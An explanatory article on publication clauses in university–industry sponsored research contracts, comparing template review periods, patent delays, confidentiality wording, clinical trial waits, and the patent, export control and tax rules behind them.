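# Freedom-to-publish clauses in university–industry research contracts

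## Who decides whether sponsored research is published

When a company sponsors research at a university, the publication clause in their contract determines whether and when the researchers may publish their findings. This clause usually lets the company read a paper before the researchers submit it to a journal, but leaves the decision to publish with the university. Administrators call this arrangement freedom to publish. Some contracts instead give the company no say, while others let it block publication permanently.

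Businesses supplied only $6.4 billion, or 5.4%, of the $117.7 billion that American universities spent on research and development in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government supplied 55%. About half of the business money went to the health sciences, and only $188 million to computer and information sciences. These figures cover only money, but companies can also provide a compound, a dataset or the use of a machine without charge, usually under a contract with its own publication terms. Stanford's Industrial Contracts Office, part of the university's technology licensing office, manages nearly 5,000 active agreements (Stanford OTL, 2025).

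### The parties and the contracts office

A sponsored research agreement between a university and a sponsor sets out the work, the payment, who owns any inventions and the terms of publication. The professor who runs the project, called the principal investigator, is usually not a party to it. Some contracts require the investigator's signature, but University of Pittsburgh's *Contract Basics* explains that the investigator signs under a "Read and Understood" heading to acknowledge the duties, without becoming a party. At the University of Michigan, only central offices can sign. According to its *Understanding Signature Authority*, one office signs research contracts up to $250,000, others sign larger ones, and a separate office handles transfers of research materials. A professor who signs anyway risks personal liability. The sponsor also gains little, because under University of Utah's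 *Policies & Compliance*, such a contract does not bind the university, which does not have to provide laboratory space or staff for the project.

The contracts office compares the company's draft with university policy, negotiates the terms that conflict, and signs the contract or arranges the signature. Much of its value comes from having no paper of its own at stake in the project. A professor who badly wants the money or the samples may accept terms that prove unacceptable to a doctoral student on the same project three years later.

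Stanford Medicine's *Contract Negotiation* lists publication rights, along with confidentiality and intellectual property, among six matters that often need negotiation and may delay a clinical trial contract. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), an American body in which companies and universities write shared guidance on research contracts, cites a 2010 study in which trial contracts took an average of 103 days to negotiate, or 73 days where the parties used a master agreement.

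### What each side wants

UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019) is the fullest joint statement of the company and university positions. It presents each side's perspective and then a list of principles.

Companies want to control the confidential information they brought to the project, and may require researchers to delete it from a paper. They also care about timing, because publishing too early can rule out a patent. They want their employees to be properly credited, and they do not want a paper to name colleagues who took no part. If a company employee is a co-author, the company may want to approve the paper or at least edit that employee's share of it.

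Universities do research largely in order to publish it. Professors need papers for promotion and tenure, and students need a thesis. Universities also have legal reasons to keep their research open, including their tax exemption and the export rules, which a later section explains. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights*, Ohio's state universities will "rarely, if ever" let a sponsor withhold results, but they will typically let the sponsor review a paper to check whether it discloses the sponsor's proprietary information and to preserve patent rights.

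Those two purposes are also the two main company concerns in the accord, so most negotiations have an obvious compromise. UIDP considers a delay for patent filing generally sufficient to solve the timing problem. The harder conflict arises when a company dislikes the finding, and the accord offers little help with this. It is a consensus document, and it lists no company interest in keeping an unwelcome result out of print. The closest it comes is a remark that early publication may set off public reactions, for which it suggests adding safe harbour statements, protective language that securities regulators allow. If a company wants to treat the results themselves as a trade secret, UIDP regards that as generally incompatible with the university's aim of publishing. UIDP also holds that researchers and companies should make no side agreements about the timing, review or content of publications,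 because the contracts office can't negotiate terms it hasn't seen.

### Four powers over one manuscript

Suppose a battery company pays a university chemistry group to test a new electrolyte additive. The group finds that cells containing the additive lose capacity quickly in hot conditions. It also finds a coating that slows the loss. The draft paper reports both results, and its methods section gives the additive's formula, which the company disclosed in confidence.

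If the company has only a right to comment, it can tell the authors that their oven ran hotter than any car battery would. The authors consider the point, perhaps add a sentence, and submit the paper with the result unchanged. Under the University of Rochester's *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement*, a standard contract for multi-site drug and device trials, the institution must consider the sponsor's comments in good faith but need not adopt any of them.

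A right to delay lets the company postpone publication. If the research produces a coating that may be patentable, for example, the company can ask the authors to hold the paper while its lawyers prepare a patent application. When the delay ends, the authors publish the paper with all its results.

A redaction right lets the company have its confidential information removed from the paper. It can have the formula removed because it supplied the formula under a promise of secrecy. It cannot have the loss of capacity removed, because the group measured that itself, unless the contract defines confidential information broadly enough to include the project's own results. Even a narrow deletion can do harm, since readers cannot repeat the experiment without the formula. The University of Rochester template therefore has the institution delete the sponsor's information only to the extent that the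 paper can still present and interpret the results completely and accurately.

Under an approval right, or veto, the company can refuse permission to publish the loss of capacity because it doesn't want its customers to know about it, even if no patent or secret is at stake. UIDP treats such rights as rare. Some universities never accept them, while others do in special circumstances, such as national security or public health. UIDP thinks the rights should then last only for a limited time.

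What looks like a review clause can also contain an approval right. A sample trial contract in University of Nevada, Reno's *554. IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research* requires the sponsor to review a manuscript without unreasonable delay and provides that "approval shall not be withheld unreasonably". This is softer than a flat veto, and the institution may publish if the sponsor does not respond in time, but the wording still implies that the paper needs approval. If the two sides disagree, they must discuss the contents until they find a solution that satisfies both, so a determined sponsor could delay publication by refusing to agree.

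The order from comment to veto is only approximate. A student a few weeks from a thesis deadline may lose more from a delay than from the deletion of a formula. Without a time limit, a weaker power can also block publication as a veto would. The battery company could delay the paper indefinitely, or the authors could have to wait for comments that the company never sends. This is why UIDP ties the right to comment to a limited period and adds that a company's inaction should not hold up publication. The next section covers the wording and day counts that achieve this.

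### How the kind of agreement changes the answer

A company that makes a gift should get none of the four powers. UIDP's *Contract Accords Supplement Numbers 11–15* (2013) lists company review of draft publications among the conditions that conflict with gift status, along with required progress reports and company oversight of how the university uses the gift. A battery company that wants to see the paper before publication has to sign a research contract instead. The same guidance warns companies that some professors may encourage them to call their support a gift because a gift leaves the professor freer.

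Sponsored research agreements usually let the sponsor comment on a manuscript, delay publication for a limited time and have material redacted, but do not require the sponsor's approval to publish. There are exceptions. The University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* protect the right to publish and graduate students' right to defend a thesis without interference, but they let the university waive publication in very limited cases, when no public funding, student involvement or other factor requires the work to be published.

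Clinical trial agreements usually follow the same pattern but add a waiting period. One hospital may have too few patients to support a sound conclusion, so sites commonly agree not to publish their own results until the investigators have published the combined results. Under the University of Rochester template, a site may publish alone once the joint paper is out, a fixed period has passed without one, or the sponsor confirms that there will be none. A contract can also give the sponsor ownership of the trial data while the institution keeps the right to publish from them, as the Rochester template does.

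Paid testing reverses the presumption that the university may publish. In these contracts, the company wants to use the university's equipment or technical skill, typically for routine measurements on its own samples. According to UIDP's *Contract Accord 13* (2013), such a contract may say nothing about publication, forbid it, or require the company's approval, and the company owns the data and the results. The justification is that routine testing seldom produces anything worth publishing. That is reasonable for the tensile strength of a steel sample, but much less convincing for a product safety test, because the public may want to know the result. Whether a contract is labelled as research or testing can therefore determine whether the university may publish. The battery group's measurements would be publishable under a sponsored research agreement but could remain the company's property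 under a testing agreement.

Companies and universities often sign non-disclosure agreements before there is a project, so that they can exchange confidential information while they decide whether to work together, as UIDP's *Contract Accord 9* (2019) describes. These agreements usually restrict what the company disclosed and leave later results to a later contract. Part of the risk is that a company may ask an individual researcher to sign. Stanford University's *Export Controls* (2021) guidance explains that the researcher then signs personally and not for Stanford, and that such agreements frequently contain terms that violate the university's research policy. Stanford tells its researchers to question any limit on publication immediately with the appropriate office.

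Universities have even less control over private consulting. The University of Iowa describes a consulting agreement as a personal one to which the university is not a party, and warns faculty to check that it does not restrict their right to publish genuine university research. Mello, Murtagh and colleagues (2018) note in *Beyond financial conflicts of interest* that a consulting contract may require the company's approval before the consultant publishes, even for work done outside the consultancy. They interviewed 118 administrators, who represented 73% of American schools of medicine and public health. At 35% of institutions, administrators would not review a consulting contract even if the professor asked. Among the 73 institutions that did review them, 23% looked for restrictions on publication, and 38% could stop a professor from signing. About a third of life sciences faculty consult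 for industry, so the lack of review could have affected many of them. The interviews date from 2011, and practice may have tightened since.

### When the company pays nothing

Data use agreements and material transfer agreements cover research for which a company may supply data or materials rather than money. For data, UIDP's *Contract Accord 14* (2019) recommends that the provider see a paper before publication, so that it can identify any sensitive data it does not want published and have them changed or removed. The 2013 version was narrower, covering only confidential information and personal information that the researchers had not properly anonymised. Both versions concern the data that the company supplied, and neither gives the company a say over the conclusions.

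A contract for the supply of research materials can prevent publication even if no clause mentions a veto. A company may send a free compound together with confidential information about it, which readers may need to make sense of the results. The University of Maryland (2024) warns that a researcher who has promised to keep that information secret may never be able to publish. UIDP's *Contract Accord 10* (2019) states that terms with this effect are inappropriate and that the parties should remove them, limit them in time or soften them. It also notes that companies provide proprietary materials as a courtesy and that no researcher has a right to them, which weakens the university's bargaining position.

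An AI developer that lets outsiders study its model is in much the same position as the supplier of a free compound. It may pay the researchers nothing, but they cannot do the work without its model, so it can attach conditions to the agreement that gives them access. It may want to comment on the paper, delay it while engineers fix a flaw the researchers found, remove details of how the model works, or decide whether the paper is published. In one respect, a developer that runs the model on its own computers has more control than a chemical supplier, because it can close the researcher's account halfway through the study, whereas a laboratory has the compound once it is delivered. A researcher who accepts the terms alone, or who works outside a university, may also have no contracts office to strike out a bad clause.

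## How a standard publication clause works

A standard publication clause sets a timetable for review. The researchers send the sponsor their manuscript, and the sponsor has a fixed number of days to object. If the sponsor wants to patent something in the paper, the university waits for a further fixed period before publishing. The Ohio Attorney General's *Master Sponsored Agreement*, a template for the state's public universities, sets this out in three sentences. The National Academies' *Research Agreement*, a model contract from the 1980s by the bodies that advise the American government on science, already had an almost identical clause, with blanks for the number of months.

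### The steps in order

The review period starts when the sponsor receives the text. Under the Ohio template, researchers may present or publish their methods and results wherever they choose, provided the sponsor receives a copy before any journal, editor or other third party does. This requirement covers papers, theses, conference talks and, on a plain reading, preprints. A British counterpart, *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), applies to abstracts, articles, repository deposits and conference presentations, but lets staff and students discuss the work in the university's own seminars and lectures without sending the company anything first. The model belongs to the Lambert toolkit, a set of voluntary contracts that a British working group wrote for universities and companies to adapt.

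Whether the notice period is counted back from submission or from publication can make a difference of weeks to the authors. The Ohio and British models require notice a set time before submission, so the authors cannot send the paper to a journal until the notice period ends. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), which universities and companies use for joint projects under the European Union's research programme, requires notice a set time before publication. Because journals usually take months to referee a paper, authors under DESCA can often send it to the journal and to their partners on the same day. The risk falls on the partners, because an editor and several referees may read about an invention before anyone has filed for a patent. The 2024 text is version 2.0. BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) reports that version 2.1 followed in March 2026 and describes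 DESCA as the de facto standard for EU-funded projects.

During the review period, the sponsor reads the paper and decides whether to object. A careful clause lists the permitted grounds. Ohio's template allows an objection only if the paper contains patentable material that needs protection. Most others also allow objections over the sponsor's confidential information. DESCA also requires the objecting partner to request precise changes, which helps the authors because they can do little with a general complaint.

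The sponsor may also comment on the science, but the authors need not follow the comments. A University of Cincinnati rule in the Ohio Administrative Code's *Research* (2005) allows up to 90 days for comments, provided the contract does not require the author to accept any. That is a long wait for optional advice, and templates with shorter review periods include comments in the same period as the rest of the sponsor's review.

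Next, the university removes the sponsor's secrets. How much it removes depends on how the contract defines confidential information. A model clause from the National Academies covers only information that one party gave the other and designated in writing as confidential. It exempts anything that is public, that the recipient already had, that a third party lawfully supplied, that the recipient developed independently, or that the law requires the recipient to disclose. Under that definition, the battery company from the previous section can have its formula deleted from the paper, but not the finding about loss of capacity.

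Ohio State's *Template Sponsored Research Agreement* (2019) gives the sponsor this deletion "as a matter of right" and states that the right does not limit the researchers' freedom to publish their results. Its definition of confidential information is broader than that of the National Academies because it also covers unmarked information that the university should reasonably have known to be confidential. Both models try to limit the confidential information exchanged to what the project needs, so that there is less to delete before publication.

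If the sponsor wants a patent, a second waiting period starts before publication. The National Academies clause ends it after 75 days or on the day of filing, whichever is sooner. The Ohio template sets only a maximum of 60 days. Under that template, the university files the application itself, at the sponsor's direction and expense, so it has some control over how soon the filing happens. A university that files in the second week could argue that there is no longer a reason to wait, but the sponsor could point to the 60 days in the text.

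When the review period ends, the authors can publish without asking the sponsor again. Ohio's clause does not cover changes made to a paper during peer review. If a referee demands a new experiment, the sponsor might argue that the revised text is a new proposed publication with its own review period, so the parties would do well to settle this in advance.

The parties also need to decide how long the duty to send papers lasts. UIDP points out that results are usually published after the research contract has ended, and advises the parties to write the review rights accordingly. DESCA's procedure ends one year after the project because, according to its drafting notes, partners need a definite end to their duty to consult each other. In the British model, the right to publish and the steps for giving notice both survive termination.

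### The day counts compared

Lawyers at the University of Texas use the UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* to fix clauses that sponsors have drafted. The checklist treats 10 to 60 days as reasonable for review and 30 to 90 days for patents. Longer periods are possible case by case, but the lawyer should discuss them with the investigator before work begins. The table compares these ranges with the fixed terms in the templates.

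| Model | Time to review or object | Further delay for a patent | Longest hold | If the sponsor does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Attorney General | 30 days | Up to 60 days from the objection | 90 days | Authors may submit after day 30 |
| Ohio State | 30 days | Up to 60 days from the end of the review | 90 days | Authors may publish after day 30 |
| National Academies | 45 days | 75 days, or until filing if sooner | 120 days | Authors may submit after day 45 |
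| UT System | 10 to 60 days | 30 to 90 days | 150 days at the top of both ranges | The checklist has no rule |
| *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* | 15 or 30 days to object, within a notice of 30, 60 or 90 days | A number of months that the parties fill in | Depends on that number | Authors may go ahead, but an optional phrase still protects the company's secrets |
| DESCA | 30 days to object, within a notice of 45 days | Up to 90 days from the objection | 120 days, if the authors have dealt with the objection | Authors may publish after day 45 |

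The total delays are fairly similar. A sponsor with no objection delays publication by between ten days and three months, and one that wants a patent can usually delay it by three to five months. The National Academies volume describes the combined period as generally less than 120 days, so its own model clause is at the upper end of normal practice. The volume also suggests shorter periods for fast-moving fields.

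These periods are also negotiable. The Ohio Attorney General presents 30 and 60 days as defaults that a state university may extend modestly in special circumstances. DESCA itself departs from the default in the EU grant agreement behind it, which is 15 days unless the partners agree otherwise. It suggests that a consortium might set different periods for papers, abstracts and monographs. This is sensible because a 45-day notice period is a nuisance for a journal article but can rule out a conference whose call for abstracts closes in three weeks.

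### One manuscript under the Ohio template

The battery group emails its paper to the company on Monday 1 February 2027, and the company receives it that day. The company has 30 days after receipt to object, so its last day is Wednesday 3 March.

Say the company wants a patent on the coating, and its objection reaches the university on 3 March. The university must then hold the paper for at most 60 days, until Sunday 2 May. The authors can submit it on Monday 3 May, even if nobody has filed a patent application.

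Under this arrangement, a sponsor gets the full 90 days described by the Ohio Attorney General only if it objects on the last possible day. If the company had objected on 11 February, the hold would have ended on 12 April. The template therefore gives a company a reason to delay its objection. Ohio State's version removes that reason by starting the 60 days at the end of the review period, so the hold ends on 2 May whenever the company objects.

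If the company does not reply, its right to object lapses at the end of 3 March and the authors submit on 4 March. The template contains no sentence stating that silence means consent, and it doesn't need one, because the researchers have the right to publish from the start and only a timely objection suspends it. An objection that arrives on 10 March is too late under the clause, although a university that hoped to license the coating might choose to wait anyway.

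Both dates depend on when the company receives the paper. The template allows notices by post, fax or email, and a paper that the group posted on 1 February might not arrive until the 5th. The company could then object until 7 March and delay publication until 6 May. Sending the paper by email and getting an acknowledgement avoids a dispute over when it arrived.

The hold applies to the whole paper, including the finding about lost capacity, which nobody could patent. The authors could leave out the coating and publish the rest separately, but the shorter paper would arguably need its own 30-day review, so this would be worth doing in February but not in April.

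The template does not help the company protect its formula either. It has no step for removing secrets and no confidentiality article, so the company would have to rely on a separate non-disclosure agreement or on the authors' goodwill. The Ohio Attorney General suggests that a sponsor can use the 90 days to negotiate wording that leaves out its intellectual property, but the clause does not oblige the authors to agree. A company with real secrets to protect would reasonably ask for something closer to Ohio State's text.

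Under the National Academies clause, the same paper could be published from 18 March if the company raised no objection. If the company made a patent request, it could delay publication until 1 June or the filing date, whichever came first.

### Wording that undoes the promise

A contract can set acceptable time limits in its publication clause and still prevent publication if another article takes away the right to publish. Two of the six questions in the UT System checklist concern the articles on data ownership and confidentiality rather than the publication clause.

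Problems are easier to miss in the confidentiality article. The checklist gives an example in which the university must keep secret any confidential information "disclosed to or developed by" it under the agreement. The words "or developed by" extend an ordinary promise to protect what the company supplied, so that it can cover every measurement the battery group makes. The contract then permits publication in one article and forbids it in another. The checklist's remedy is a cross-reference that makes the duty of secrecy subject to the right to publish. Ohio's template achieves the same effect by opening its publication clause with "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary".

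Sponsor ownership of the data may do less harm, though it looks more alarming. A company can own the data while the university keeps the right to publish from them, as in the University of Rochester's trial template. The checklist again recommends a cross-reference to the publication right. The main danger is a contract that treats everything the company owns as confidential.

*Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018), another Lambert contract, does this through its definitions. It divides the results between the university and the company, and each side's confidential information includes the results it owns. The company may then prevent publication of its own results if it cannot patent them or has chosen not to. One optional definition gives the company all results directly related to the characteristics or use of its materials. Under that option, the battery company would own the finding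 about the additive's loss of capacity in hot conditions and could stop the group from publishing it.

A reader of the toolkit's short descriptions would not expect this. The list of models in *University and business collaboration agreements* says that university staff and students have "Academic Publication Rights" under Agreement 4A. It is more direct about Agreement 5, which it recommends for contract research and says does not permit academic publication. The first Lambert model defines confidential information the same way as 4A, but the definition is harmless there because the university owns all the results.

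The toolkit also includes a fast-track agreement for testing treatments for Ebola and Zika, produced by Public Health England, then the government's health protection agency. According to the overview page of *University and business collaboration agreements*, the company owns the intellectual property, but confidential information excludes results, and the institution may publish them even if they are poor or negative. Commercial ownership and free publication can therefore coexist, provided the contract doesn't define results as confidential.

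Another common defect is a delay with no end date. If a contract holds the paper "until a patent application is filed" and sets no maximum, a slow filing can delay publication indefinitely. The British models limit the patent delay but leave the number of months blank, so the protection depends on what the parties fill in. DESCA caps the delay at 90 days but weakens the cap by allowing publication after that only if the authors have addressed the objection. A partner must not unreasonably keep objecting once the authors have taken appropriate measures, but there is no deadline for resolving a disagreement over what is appropriate.

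A phrase in Wright State University's *Sponsored Research Agreement* has a similar effect. This template matches the Ohio clause almost word for word, but after an objection the university "shall redact the disputed information" as well as hold the paper for up to 60 days. It isn't clear why the university should do both. If the redaction lasts only as long as the hold, it adds nothing. If it is permanent, the coating never appears in the paper, and the sponsor can use a clause meant to allow time for a patent filing to remove the university's own discovery.

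Where the contract requires the sponsor's "prior written consent", a sponsor's failure to reply also blocks publication. The UT System tells its lawyers to replace "approve" or "consent" with "review". That may not be enough, because the clause also needs a date after which the authors can proceed. Bowling Green State University in Ohio says in *Common Contracting Concerns* that it goes ahead if the sponsor has raised no concerns by the end of the review period, usually 30 days.

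Under some contracts, a company's silence permits publication of some material but not all. An optional phrase in the first Lambert model lets the paper proceed after the deadline but still requires written consent to publish the company's own confidential information. That is defensible, because a company should not lose the secrecy of a formula by missing an email. DESCA likewise requires written approval before one partner publishes another's unpublished results. Each partner can therefore decide whether its own results are first published, but a paper that depends on two partners' measurements needs both to agree.

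The side agreements that UIDP opposes can bypass the clause. For example, a professor might promise the company by email to delay publication until after a product launch. Such a promise may also endanger the university's exemption from export controls. Ohio's template offers some protection because it prevails over conflicting documents unless they are expressly meant to replace it and authorised representatives of both parties have signed them, so a professor's email would not override it.

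An exception may also appear in an annex that the contracts office has seen but not read closely. Ohio State's template lets researchers publish their results anywhere "unless specifically agreed to otherwise" in the statement of work, the technical description at the back of the contract. A scientist on each side usually drafts that document, and one sentence in it could reverse the publication clause.

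### When waiting for a joint paper is legitimate

Clinical trial sites usually wait for a joint paper because one hospital may have too few patients for a reliable result. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, and 20 hospitals each give it to 15 patients and a placebo to 15 others. By chance alone, the drug group would have fewer recoveries than the placebo group at roughly four or five of the hospitals. If one of those hospitals published first, doctors would read that a useful drug does harm. With all 600 patients combined, the chance of such a reversal falls below 1%.

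The argument justifies waiting for the data, but not for a sponsor that never writes the joint paper. A sponsor has little reason to hurry after a disappointing trial, so the contract needs a deadline after which each site may publish alone. The University of Cincinnati rule in the Ohio Administrative Code allows a wait of up to 12 months after the trial ends. The UT System accepts 18 to 24 months and requires some limit.

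The starting point of the waiting period matters as much as its length. The UT System prefers to count from the day its own site finishes, while Cincinnati's 12 months run from the end of the whole trial. If the site finishes in January 2027 and the trial in January 2028, an 18-month wait counted the UT System's way ends in July 2028, but Cincinnati's 12-month wait lasts until January 2029. Cincinnati's date would be later still if other sites struggled to recruit patients and delayed the end of the trial.

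A site's right to publish alone is also of little use if it cannot analyse its own data. In a blinded trial, neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. The randomisation codes record this, and the sponsor may hold them. Cincinnati requires the contract to let its researchers ask the sponsor for these codes and any other information they reasonably need. A stronger clause would oblige the sponsor to hand over the codes by a certain date.

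The statistical argument mostly does not apply outside multi-site studies, but the UT System notes that sponsors occasionally ask to publish first in other kinds of research too. The battery group's experiment is complete in itself, so a requirement to wait for the company's own paper would only let the company publish its account first. The checklist also advises against raising joint publication if a sponsor's draft does not mention it, even if the study has many sites.

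### The academic baseline

UIDP's accord on publication ends with ten principles, six of which limit what a sponsor can do. The ten include the positions already described on review, patent delays, side agreements and trade secrets. They also provide that universities should delete or modify the company's confidential information and that delays should not jeopardise students' progress.

The other four are about cooperation. They state that the university's main missions are teaching and producing new knowledge, and that timely publication can help open markets. Authorship should follow the customs of the field, and joint projects should preferably lead to joint papers. If the university decides not to publish the findings, the company may do so itself.

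These principles and the better templates support five tests for any publication clause. Together they form an academic baseline:

1. **There is a fixed time limit.** The contract states how many days the sponsor has for review and for any patent delay, and the authors may publish when they run out. A wait for a joint paper needs its own deadline. DESCA's 90 days fall short of this test because they depend on whether the authors have addressed the objection.

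2. **Silence does not block.** If the sponsor misses the deadline, the authors go ahead without chasing a reply. The contract may still protect secrets that the sponsor supplied, as the optional phrase in the British model does.

3. **The sponsor reviews only for secrets and patents.** It may comment on anything, but only these two grounds can force a deletion or a delay. DESCA goes further by allowing an objection where publication would significantly harm a partner's legitimate interests in its results or in what it brought to the project. A company could try to use that ground against an unwelcome finding.

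4. **There is no approval right.** This includes a veto in softer words, such as a duty to agree on the contents before submission. The test is stricter than UIDP's position, which tolerates temporary approval rights in rare cases.

5. **The results are not themselves the sponsor's confidential information.** The sponsor may own the data or the patents, provided the duty of secrecy covers only what it brought to the project. Agreement 4A fails here, despite its review period and its rule on silence.

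## Why the delay is short: patents, export rules, tax and students

Most templates give a sponsor an extra 60 to 90 days because of patent law. A company can lose the right to a patent in much of the world if a paper appears before the company files an application, but filing takes only weeks. American export and tax rules discourage any longer restriction, and even the permitted delay can be a problem for students with thesis deadlines. None of these rules prohibits a university from giving a sponsor a veto over publication.

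### Patents

Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, and in Europe an invention is generally not new if its inventor has already published it. An application for the battery group's coating would fail at the European Patent Office if the group had published its paper even one day before filing. The European Patent Office's *Non-prejudicial disclosures* lists two exceptions, both for disclosures within the six months before filing. One covers an evident abuse against the applicant, and the other display at an officially recognised international exhibition. Neither covers an ordinary journal article or conference talk.

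The United States gives inventors a grace period of 12 months to file for a patent after they disclose an invention publicly, though the disclosure may rule out patents abroad, according to the US patent office's guide *Provisional Application for Patent*. If the battery company wanted only an American patent, the group could publish at once and the company would still have a year to file. The delay in the contract therefore mainly protects foreign patents.

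Universities have more trouble with the European rule than companies do. For *The European patent system and the grace period* (2022), the European Patent Office surveyed organisations that had applied for European patents between 2018 and 2020. European universities estimated that they had postponed a disclosure for 12.1% of their applications, and that early disclosure had prevented another 7.8%. For large European companies, the figures were 2.3% and 0.8%. In 71% of the cases where early disclosure prevented an application, the universities also lost a chance to develop or commercialise the invention. American companies lost more applications to early disclosure (7.2%) than they saved by postponing disclosure (4.1%), possibly because they were used to a grace period at home.

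A provisional application is a quick way to secure a US filing date. It needs a written description of the invention, any drawings needed to understand it, the inventors' names, a cover sheet and a fee. It does not need formal claims, which define what a patent covers, and the patent office does not examine it. If time is short, a lawyer could file the battery group's manuscript almost unchanged.

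That would be risky, because the applicant cannot add new matter later and the original description must support any later claims. If the group tested the coating at only one thickness, the company may want to describe or test others before it files. It also has to identify the inventors and decide whether a patent is worth the expense. Thirty days is usually enough for the paperwork, and 90 days leaves some time for an extra experiment.

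Filing a provisional application also postpones the expensive decisions. According to the USPTO, the company then has 12 months to assess the invention's commercial potential before it files a full application. The provisional filing also starts a priority year under the Paris Convention, an international patent treaty, during which the company can apply abroad and claim the original filing date. If it files on 1 April 2027, the researchers can publish the next day and the company can wait until spring 2028 to decide about Europe. If it misses that deadline, the published paper could prevent it from patenting the invention through a new application.

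A company might still want a longer delay because, in Europe, the paper could count against patents on later improvements that the first application did not describe. A company with a large development programme might therefore prefer to publish nothing until the programme ends. But waiting protects its lead over competitors more than it protects the patent on what the group found, and if the company also delays filing, a rival may file first. Once an application fully describes the coating, the company no longer needs to delay the paper to protect that invention.

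### Export rules and foreign students

American export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. They apply to military technology and to much civilian technology with military uses. Most university research is exempt as fundamental research, but the exemption depends on the researchers' freedom to publish.

The exemption reflects a Cold War policy. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences study found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as National Security Decision Directive 189, then made it policy to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controlling federally funded research,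 the government was to classify it. The directive distinguished fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, from proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily restrict.

Although the directive covers only federally funded work, the export regulations apply a similar distinction to company-funded research. The current rule, section 734.8 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*), exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A sponsor may review the paper only to protect patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay, or to check that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. The academic baseline allows review on the same two grounds.

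The rule does not define "temporary" in days. UMass Chan Medical School treats a review of up to 90 days as acceptable, but that is the school's own threshold. A university that agreed to a six-month delay for a complicated patent filing could argue that the delay was still temporary, but that argument would be much harder to make if the delay had no end date.

An approval right can end the exemption even if the sponsor never uses it, because the definition of fundamental research requires that researchers "have not accepted restrictions" for proprietary reasons. A checklist from Louisiana Tech University (2019) accepts sponsor review but warns that requiring sponsor approval forfeits the exemption. It also flags contracts that let the sponsor claim the results as proprietary or as a trade secret, so a broad definition of confidential information can also end the exemption.

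The effect of a sponsor's right to comment is less clear. The Ohio Attorney General thinks review for any purpose beyond the two in the rule will probably end the exemption, while Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* advises staff to look at the specific terms. A right to comment on the science will probably not end the exemption if the authors can ignore the comments, since they remain free to publish.

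Losing the exemption matters most for foreign students. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology inside the United States with a foreign national who is not a permanent resident counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Suppose the battery group includes a doctoral student from India. With the exemption, she can work on the project and see all its results. If the company has a veto, the university must first find out whether the coating technology is on a control list and whether sharing it with an Indian national requires a licence. If a licence is required, her colleagues cannot show her the controlled results until the university gets it.

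Many results would not need a licence, but the university would still have to check. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (2020) calls this kind of control difficult and impracticable in university buildings generally open to the whole research community. Universities obtain few export licences and mostly rely on companies to classify the items they export.

Under a note to section 734.8, results qualify for the exemption again once all restrictions on publication have expired or the parties have removed them. A temporary veto therefore suspends the exemption only for a time, but this may happen at the worst time, while the student is still in the laboratory.

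UIDP points out that the exemption covers the results of the research but not controlled information that goes into it, and even a perfect publication clause does not change that. The additive's formula could need its own licence before the student sees it. Separate regulations govern military technology, and the Ohio Attorney General notes that they do not expressly allow sponsor review, even for patents or proprietary information. A contract for military research may therefore need a narrower review clause than an ordinary one.

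### Taxes on secret research

Under American tax law, charities that do scientific research must serve the public. A Treasury regulation, reproduced in the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), lists several ways to do this, including publishing the results and aiding the scientific education of students. These count even if the sponsor owns the patents.

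*Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) applied the IRS's publication test to company-sponsored work. It concerned a scientific organisation that gave its sponsors the results and patent rights. The organisation usually published soon after a project ended, waiting only for a reasonable opportunity to secure patents, and the IRS accepted this. For some projects, however, it agreed to keep the results secret, or to withhold them while the sponsor delayed filing for patents to control when the results became public. The IRS treated those projects as an unrelated business.

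The ruling comes close to requiring the standard patent delay. The organisation must publish as promptly as is reasonably possible without endangering the sponsor's patent rights, and the sponsor must pursue those rights with reasonable diligence. The organisation must also publish substantially all the results that would be useful to the public, so the patent document alone is not enough. A right to redact the main findings could therefore fail the test even if the paper came out on time.

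The penalty is smaller than universities sometimes imply. Under the Treasury regulation, a university can do some research outside its charitable purpose without losing its tax exemption, as long as such research is not its primary purpose. A single contract that lets a sponsor veto publication would therefore not end the exemption.

The university might not owe tax even on the income from that contract. The Association of American Universities' *Unrelated Business Income Tax* (2021) lists industry-sponsored research as taxable if the results are not public, and the U.S. Code (2023) applies the tax to state universities too. But the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* cites an exclusion, section 512(b)(8), for research that a college, university or hospital performs "for any person", and William & Mary's *Unrelated Business Income Tax (UBIT)* treats sponsored research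 income as exempt whether the work is fundamental or applied. The 1976 ruling does not discuss this provision. A university can therefore reasonably argue that it owes no tax, but an independent research institute could not rely on the same provision.

### Buildings financed with tax-exempt bonds

Many universities fund laboratories with bonds whose interest is free of income tax, so investors accept a lower rate. In exchange, the law limits private business use of the building. The limit is 10% of the bond issue for most public institutions and 5% for charities, according to UIDP's *Tax Exempt Bonds and Research Contracts* (2021).

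Sponsored research can count as private use, but the main tests concern patents, licences and price, not publication. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2007-47* (2007) sets out two safe harbours for basic research. Under one, the sponsor pays a competitive price for any technology it uses, and the parties set that price once the technology is available. Under the other, the university controls the research and owns any patents, while the sponsor gets at most a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence. Carnegie Mellon University likewise says the risk arises when sponsors do not pay fair market royalties.

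A veto matters only indirectly, and mainly at private non-profit universities. These universities qualify for the safe harbours only if they do not use the building for an unrelated business, and the 1976 ruling classified secret research as unrelated business. A contract with a veto could therefore count towards the 5% limit even if the university owed no tax on the income. State universities qualify as government bodies, so this restriction does not affect them.

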